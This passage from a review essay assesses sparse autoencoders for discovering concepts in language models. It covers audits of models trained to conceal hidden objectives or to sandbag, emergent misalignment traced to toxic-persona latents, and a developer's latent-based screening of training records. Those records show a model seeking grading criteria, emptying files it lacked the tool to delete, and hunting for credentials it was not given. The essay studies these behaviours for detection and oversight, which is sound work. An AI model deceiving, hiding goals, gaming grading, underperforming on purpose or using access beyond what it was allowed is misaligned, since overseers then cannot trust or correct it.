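The comparison with NLParam is the most relevant to unsupervised discovery, because NLParam uses the target while learning its units and the SAE does not. Movva and colleagues think their method can explore a wider range of concepts because it learns units separately from predicting the target. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than their method, but partly with hypotheses such as overall disappointment with the meal, which nearly restates a low rating.

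Some of the findings were also new. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 remained significant after controlling for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. All 15 significant headline concepts added information beyond five hypotheses from previous research.

The researcher still directs the search by choosing the texts and the target, and every text needs a value for the target. This is much less direction than a probe needs, because a record of clicks does not label the texts with any concept. The findings are also correlations. The website showed readers one of two headlines at random, so a difference in clicks comes from the headlines, but headlines that mention surprise may differ from the others in other ways too. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*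 (2026) addresses part of this problem by having the researcher list other variables for the selection step to account for, which adds more direction.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can also test discovery by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model that it had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The organisers knew the right answer, so they could easily confirm a finding. But this result does not show how much SAEs contributed, because the teams could also use other tools.

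AuditBench compares individual tools for finding a model's hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

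The SAE tool recorded the model's activations on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. Another language model discarded tokens where the latents had no common theme. With chat alone, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without using activations, by generating many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

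SAEs did help in one case, with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, after it got ideas for questions from latents for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result is weak evidence of how SAEs would perform on an unfamiliar model.

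In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the latent.

The SAE tool used general prompts and did not compare the model with its original version, so latents related to the hidden behaviour had to stand out among everything else the model represented.

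The 2025 paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a similar exercise with models that deliberately underperformed. The investigating team did not try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time. The researchers later applied public SAEs and found latents whose descriptions might have served as weak evidence of deliberate errors. By then they already knew what the models were doing, and they still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team.

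### Latents linked to broad misbehaviour

Comparing a model with its earlier version narrows the search. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach to study why fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field can make it malicious in others. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when someone needed money quickly. The subject of the training data does not explain this, so they looked for concepts that would.

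They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's original training data. They recorded its activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. From the top 1,000, they kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour when added to the original model without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

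The latent with the strongest effect fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and several others fire on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to represent such characters from its original training data. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen these representations, because such characters would give bad advice, and the model would adopt the rest of their behaviour too.

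A researcher testing concepts from a list might well have left out sarcasm, so finding it counts as a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. But the researchers guided every stage before the latents were interpreted. They knew what misbehaviour they wanted to explain, had prompts that produced it, and selected latents that caused it.

Given how the ten latents were selected, it is unsurprising that they make GPT-4o misbehave. Subtracting them from the fine-tuned models is a better test, and it reduced the misbehaviour. The toxic-character latent also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main experiments. In one test, its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misbehaviour score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misbehaviour test but was more deceptive in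 other tests.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic-character latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. This is impressive, but someone who did not know about the misbehaviour would have had to recognise the important latents from their descriptions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, an August 2026 follow-up, shows how difficult that might be. The researchers sorted by hand the latents that changed most in several other models. Most had no apparent connection to misbehaviour, though latents for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all the models. The researchers chose about 30 latents per model for steering.

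Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because the misbehaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. A model can also represent the behaviour in ways other than these latents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes other research from 2026 in which penalising such latents during fine-tuning stopped working on the second pass through the data.

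### Latents in a developer's assessment

Developers have begun to use SAEs when assessing new models. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using latents to search records of the model's training for concerning behaviour. To choose the latents, it listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find a latent for each. It also added latents that had seemed notable in earlier investigations.

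The system flagged a record if one of these latents activated in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged records and removed groups where the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups.

In one flagged record, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria for grading its work. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired as the model considered emptying them.

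Most of these concepts were known in advance, so by Peng and colleagues' definition this is mainly detection. The discoveries were individual episodes, found using the latents. Reading the records confirmed what the model had done, but not that the latents' names were accurate. Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies, which cannot show whether a search of the text alone would have found them.

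Steering tests showed that a latent's name could be misleading about its effect. In one record, an earlier version of the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it had not been given, and a latent for unsafe and risky code fired. Subtracting the latent made the model less likely to search for credentials, as expected. Adding it strongly also made the search less likely, because the model then refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

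### Retrieval instead of a dictionary

Naming what an activation represents may not require a fixed dictionary. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares SAEs with HARP, an agent that explains an activation by looking up similar ones in a database. The database stores about 26 million activations from 3,900 documents, along with the text around each activation's token. HARP never sees the text that produced the activation it has to explain.

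The agent finds the stored activations most similar to the original activation, reads their texts and proposes a common theme. It then averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction, removes that direction from the original activation and searches again. Suppose the original activation is (5, 3) and the agent retrieves passages about fishing, whose activations have an average direction of (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 3), and searching with this might return passages about tax. If the results are still mostly about fishing, the agent has to refine the theme.

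Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 passages from Wikipedia. For each text, they averaged the activations of Gemma 2 9B over all tokens and used each method to produce a list of five concepts. A language model scored the lists for coverage (how many of the text's main concepts they represented) and importance (how central each listed concept was). It gave each score twice, once by comparing the list with the text and once by comparing it with concepts that people had assigned to the text.

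HARP outperformed the SAE on both measures in both data sets. Its coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The SAE's concepts were often vague.

The SAE had some disadvantages in this test. It was a public SAE trained on single-token activations, and averaging can hide a concept from it. If the encoder computes 10 for a latent on one token in ten and −2 on the rest, the average is −0.8 and the latent does not fire. The stored activations also came from single tokens, but the agent ranks them by similarity, so none has to pass a threshold. The agent could also search repeatedly, while the SAE's result came from a single list of automatic descriptions that a language model turned into concepts.

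Balasubramanian and Feizi also guided HARP. They gave it examples of suitable concepts, such as education and warfare, and told it to keep to a similar level of generality. The first database contained too little legal text for HARP to do well on the bills, so they added legal documents that did not overlap with the test. They point out that an SAE would need retraining to benefit from new text, although Koriagin and colleagues' small second SAE offers a way to do this that takes less compute.

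A more basic limitation is that the scores reward a good description of the passage. Finding a concept that the network represents but that does not appear in the text would not improve the score, even though it might be what a researcher hopes to discover. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. From a single activation recorded before the model answered a request for a hint, the activation oracle found the word or a closely related one 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. HARP needed only one search of its database.

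These results weaken the case for using a general SAE to describe individual activations, but they do not cover every kind of discovery. Movva and colleagues ranked latents by how well they predicted clicks across thousands of texts, and Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much they changed after fine-tuning. Both rankings relied on a dictionary that describes every activation with the same list of latents, whereas HARP builds a new list for each activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi did apply HARP to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, and it identified the user's gender with 94% accuracy, but they had specified gender as the target.
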